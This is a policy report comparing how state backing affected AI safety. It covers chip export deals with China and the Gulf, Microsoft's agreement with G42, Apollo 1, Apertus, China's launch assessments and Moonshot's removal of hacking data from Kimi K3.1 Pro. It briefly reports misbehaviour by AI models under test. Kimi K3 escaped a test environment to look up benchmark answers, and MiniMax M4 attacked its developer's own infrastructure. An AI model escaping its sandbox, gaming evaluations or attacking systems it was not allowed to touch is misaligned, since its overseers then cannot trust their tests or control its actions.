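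The administration's defenders argued that selling chips served American security, because Chinese developers who depend on American chips and software have less reason to buy from Huawei and can be cut off later. Critics answered that computing power was China's main shortage and that selling chips would relieve it. Whichever side is right, a revenue share gives the government a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security. A 25 per cent share of $10 billion in sales would bring in $2.5 billion, which is small in the federal budget but large for an agency that has to justify refusing the sales. The approval of a much stronger chip four months after the first deal could reflect this pressure, but it could equally reflect a president's decision to trade chips for better relations with China.

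### Chips for the Gulf

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. The same week, the Trump administration withdrew a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have capped chip sales to most countries. The rule also set security standards for large data centres and restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. These measures were meant to prevent theft and diversion, and would not have required developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

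In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. In return, the Gulf states promised large investments in the United States.

By the arithmetic used earlier for the Korean teams, 35,000 chips running for six months could perform roughly

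35,000 × (2.3 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶

operations, about five times the level at which Korean and Californian safety duties begin. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had a general AI law when Washington approved the exports. A testing condition in the licence would have been the only binding safety rule on a model of that size trained there.

Washington might not have wanted a safety condition on chip exports for several reasons. An inspector can count chips far more easily than judge a model. Buyers might see an American test of their national models as an insult to their sovereignty and turn to Chinese suppliers. The United States also had no federal law requiring such tests of its own developers, so it would have been awkward to demand them of other countries. These objections are weaker for a modest condition, such as a requirement to publish a safety framework and the results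 of the tests it promises.

Even when Washington applied export controls to a model itself, Anthropic's Mythos 5, they decided only who could use it.

### Microsoft's conditions on G42

One agreement did cover more than security. On 16 April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 would run its services on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's links to China. G42 had said in February that it had sold its Chinese investments, and it was removing Huawei equipment from its systems.

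The two companies also signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding set of commitments developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft has said it covers cybersecurity, physical security, export compliance, customer vetting and responsible AI. The responsible AI commitments cover how G42 uses the technology as well as who can access it.

The agreement may have raised G42's standards. Five weeks later G42 signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published its safety framework. The Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi's other signatory, had no comparable agreement with an American supplier and published no framework. This difference is what one would expect if a supplier's conditions had worked.

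Two organisations are too few to prove that an agreement leads a company to publish a safety framework, and they differ in other ways. G42 sells cloud services to foreign customers and needs a steady supply of American chips, so it had commercial reasons to look careful. It also had outside help with its framework. A company that expected scrutiny from Washington might have published one without any agreement.

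The public record supports some parts of the story much better than others:

- **Open to checking:** Microsoft's investment and board seat, G42's signature in Seoul, and the text of its framework.
- **Known only from the parties' descriptions:** the subjects that the assurance agreement covers, and G42's removal of Chinese equipment.
- **Unknown to outsiders:** the wording of the promises on responsible AI, who audits them, what the penalties are, and whether any chip licence has ever depended on a safety test.

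After it signed, G42 released its K2 Think model without results from tests for dangerous abilities. This is mixed evidence on whether the condition raised standards in practice. Such tests may have seemed unnecessary because the model was small, but the results would also be missing if the condition had raised standards only on paper.

Microsoft is also poorly placed to enforce the conditions. As a shareholder and supplier, it would lose money by punishing G42, and its stake is worth far more if G42 grows. The American government has a stronger position because G42 needs new licences as it expands and its chips become outdated. Each new licence renews the government's leverage, provided it is willing to refuse, whereas a government loses leverage as it pays out a grant. South Korea's ministry, which allocates computing time every six months, likewise has more leverage than a ministry that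 pays for a model in advance.

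## Projects in which state backing kept or raised safety standards

American officials have not used G42's need for chips to demand safety tests. But in the 1960s, the same government halted crewed flights in Apollo, its most prestigious project, for more than 20 months to make them safer, even though its deadline for landing on the Moon was approaching.

### Apollo after the fire

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, less than a month before the first crewed Apollo flight, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their sealed spacecraft on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and fire spreads extremely fast in those conditions. A fire broke out, probably because of an electrical arc near the floor. The rising pressure held the inward-opening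 hatch shut, and all three men died.

NASA set up a review board on the day of the Apollo 1 fire. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records the complaint that the agency was investigating itself. The board's conclusions were still harsh. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* calls the test conditions "extremely hazardous", although nobody responsible for the test had classed it as a hazard. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and staff received 209 pages of revised test procedures only the evening before the test.

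The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) describes what NASA did in response:

| What the board found | What NASA changed |
|---|---|
| Flammable materials lay close to possible sources of fire | It strictly limited their amount and position, which the senators considered the most important improvement |
| The crew could not open the hatch, which took at least 90 seconds even in normal conditions | It ordered a quick-opening hatch |
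| The spacecraft had no fire protection | It added an extinguisher that used jellied water, and an emergency oxygen supply |
| The crew sat in pure oxygen on the ground | It adapted the cabin to take air on the pad, and crews later launched in a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen |
| Nobody had prepared for a fire | It classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and required trained crews and rescue equipment at the pad |
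| Responsibilities were unclear | It redefined who was responsible for test procedures, and set up a flight safety office independent of the flight programme |

NASA kept pure oxygen during flight, at about a third of normal air pressure, because a mixture of gases could give astronauts the bends if the cabin lost pressure quickly. The board had warned that precautions against fire must not create other serious risks.

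NASA also promised that no crew would fly until the astronauts were completely satisfied with the spacecraft. At least on paper, this gave a veto to the people who would die in another accident. An AI project can't copy that directly, because the people most at risk from a misused model are outside the project.

The best evidence that stopping mattered came from James Webb, the head of NASA, who told senators in November 1967 that the new capsule included some improvements engineers already knew about when the fire broke out. NASA had left them out because adding them would have disrupted the whole timetable. The deadline did not change after the fire, so NASA and Congress had become more willing to accept delay.

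### Why NASA could afford to wait

NASA postponed the first crewed Apollo flight from March 1968 to May and then to the summer, because the redesign kept turning out larger than planned. Apollo 7 flew on 11 October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon the following July, five months before the end-of-decade deadline.

The deaths of three well-known men on the launch pad made it almost impossible to carry on as before. Nobody could treat the fire as an expected result, the way Shuttle managers later treated burned seals. Apollo Explorer records that Webb released a first progress report to Congress and the press within a week.

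The programme also had slack that was hard to see from outside. The Saturn V, the Moon rocket, first flew in November 1967 without a crew, and the lunar lander was also late, so the halt delayed one part of a project whose other parts needed more time anyway. A second version of the spacecraft was already in development, with a design that included many of the changes the board wanted. NASA told the senators that it could meet the deadline if it landed within the first nine Saturn V flights, and Apollo 11, which made the first landing, was the sixth.

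The delay made Apollo more expensive, but NASA could afford it. The estimate for the whole programme rose from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, or about 2 per cent, mostly because the launches stretched over a longer period. Congress gave NASA $511 million less than the agency had requested for that budget year, but only $50 million of the cut fell on Apollo.

The politicians who funded the project made it easier for it to run late. The committee called a Moon landing after 1969 "regrettable" and defended the target date as a management tool, but it said safety should come first even if target dates were missed, and it did not criticize the delay. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a delay into the 1970s would "in no way be a political or technical disaster". A minister who sponsors an AI model could make the same statement before a launch at no cost, but it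 would be more convincing with funding for testing. Two per cent of the 4.7 trillion won for South Korea's frontier model would be 94 billion won (about $70 million), which should pay for far more than a month of testing.

Apollo is weaker evidence that prestige protects safety than its outcome suggests. In late 1965 the programme's director wrote to the contractor, severely criticising its management, but NASA did not tell the committee. Brooke and Percy were disturbed that important shortcomings "might never have come to light" without the disaster. Fear of disgrace did not prevent the fire and may have helped to hide the contractor's problems.

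NASA's caution also had limits. In April 1968 an uncrewed Saturn V shook violently and lost two engines. NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on the rocket's next flight, that December, partly because the lander was late and partly because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might get there first. Engineers had traced the faults and tested the repairs on the ground, and the flight went well. After the fire, Congress had created a permanent safety panel to advise NASA, and that panel was still in place when the agency lost two Shuttles.

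### Apertus: publishing as part of the job

The Swiss federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the AI model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to rebuild the training data. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

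Much of the safety work concerned privacy and copyright. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected. They used a training method that discourages the model from memorising passages. They also offer a filter that removes personal data from the model's answers when people request it, and advise users to update the filter every six months. The filter is a useful partial remedy because nobody can withdraw the model from people who already have it, but it works only for users who install it.

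The technical report also covers bias, toxic language and replies to harmful requests. Its headline results do not cover whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, and the developers published no threshold at which they would have withheld the weights.

That gap probably did little harm, because Apertus is far behind the strongest models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

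6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the EU requires tests for severe risks.

Apertus is open mainly because university researchers built it. They make their reputations with work that others can repeat, and they had no commercial secret to protect. Outsiders can therefore check the model's training data as well as its behavior. A ministry could make the same openness a condition of a grant, as research funders often do, but a company that hopes to sell its model would resist, and it would be unwise to publish everything needed to reproduce a model strong enough to be dangerous. Apertus is evidence only about transparency, because as far as the public knows, its makers never had to choose between meeting a launch date and acting on a bad test result.

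### China's gate for public AI services

China promotes AI as a national strategy, and since August 2023 it has also required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register and pass a security assessment before launch. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the country's internet regulator. A provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, treats customers and competitors fairly, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

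An April 2025 national standard breaks this down into 31 kinds of risk. Its 2024 predecessor required models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions they should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a list they should, so a developer could not pass by making the model refuse everything. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

Official testing seems to affect what developers do. CAISI, the American testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. We would expect this difference if developers work hardest on the language in which officials test their models. Some of it could also come from Chinese training text, which censors have already filtered.

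Little of this addresses the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The texts that mention weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and 2025, are voluntary guidance. In December 2024, 17 companies signed voluntary commitments under a state-backed industry alliance and promised to assess models before releasing them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make evaluations for catastrophic risk mandatory.

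The registration rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't seem to stop a company from uploading weights to a foreign website, which is how most people outside China get Chinese models.

The Chinese government wants its AI companies to lead the world but still makes them pass a test before launch, which counters the common argument that a state cannot both promote an industry and regulate it. It helps that the leadership fears political content as much as it wants international standing, and that an internet regulator, not the ministry that funds research, decides which products can launch. Other governments could use the same procedure with different questions, but they would need to be as willing to refuse a domestic company as Chinese officials are over speech.

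### What changed in 2026

By mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models had become strong enough that releasing them raised a security question. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might be about to change.

In August, Z.ai, which has funding from Chinese city governments and had published no safety framework, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given this reason for a delay before (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

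On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed overseas that contain restricted technology, but not access through a developer's online service. That distinction makes sense for safety because open weights are harder to control.

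The draft has mixed aims too. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) justified the catalogue on grounds of national security and the need to keep core technology in the country. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that it came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety and on warning each other of incidents. Whatever the motive, an export ban would protect foreigners from a dangerous model without requiring anyone to test it, and Chinese users could still use it.

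*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in early December DeepSeek published a policy setting stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. It also reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model, which in tests had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax plans to offer those abilities separately to a few Chinese research institutions. These are company decisions, and no published Chinese rule yet requires them.

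### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

On 23 October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The company announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, but had kept general coding. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

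Moonshot measured the cost with a test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

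Further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, but without the removal it would have overtaken DeepSeek's model on this test. Moonshot therefore seems to have kept its promise.

The promise is weaker than a fixed threshold because it depends on what other developers have released. If one of them releases a model that is better at hacking, every company with Moonshot's rule may release one that is just as capable.

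Moonshot lost little commercially. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model gained 11 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot gave up points on a test that few customers use to compare models, whereas Mistral was advertising its hacking scores that same month. Like Mistral, Moonshot committed to a date in advance, promising at launch in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they did.

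No published account of the launch mentions an order or request from the Chinese state. China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in crediting the government, presents the removal as Moonshot's own decision. The export draft had appeared only a week earlier. By then Moonshot had trained two versions of the model to compare them, so it must have planned the removal before the draft came out, though it could have known what officials were preparing.

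Foreign governments had put more visible pressure on the company. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in the joint test, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot also hoped to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, when investors would dislike a scandal.

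The Chinese state's known contribution was publicity. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* celebrated K3's size. Moonshot's decision therefore shows that a company can exercise restraint while officials promote it, but the decision is poor evidence that state backing produces restraint.

### Which protections other projects could copy

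Four features did most of the protective work in these cases, and no case had all four in full:

| Case | Gate before release | Tester with its own access and a right to publish | Money for delay | Failure that outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo after 1967 | Yes, run by NASA itself | Partly: a board of mostly NASA staff, but a public report | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus | None published | Anyone, but only after release | Public funding, with no known delay | Rarely |
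| China's registration | Yes, for content | The regulator has access but does not publish test results | None | Yes, for political content |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Only the company's own rule | None known before launch | Private investors' money | Rarely |

The gate is the easiest to copy because it needs only a rule and someone willing to apply it. South Korea's ministry already enforced such a rule for originality. A company's own rule is less secure because the company can drop it when a rival pulls ahead, as several American developers did with their promises to pause.

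An independent tester is the feature these projects most often lack. The nearest example is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model in which neither government had a stake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, shows that a state can create a body with access and the power to refuse a licence. A national AI programme could copy it. Microsoft's agreement with G42 falls well short of this, since outsiders don't know who audits the promises.

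Of the four projects, only Apollo is known to have had public money that paid for a long delay. Funding for delays is one of the few clear advantages of state backing. The money has to be budgeted in advance, because a ministry that needs more after a bad result must first announce that result, and may prefer to keep quiet and go without the money.

Of the conditions that kept or raised safety standards in these projects, a publicly visible failure is the hardest to reproduce for AI. When a spacecraft burned, everyone knew whose it was, but investigators may never trace an attack to an open-weight national model. Published test results are the best substitute. A report showing that a national model helps amateurs attack a power grid would embarrass its sponsor, and if it came out before the weights were released, a delay could still help prevent harm.
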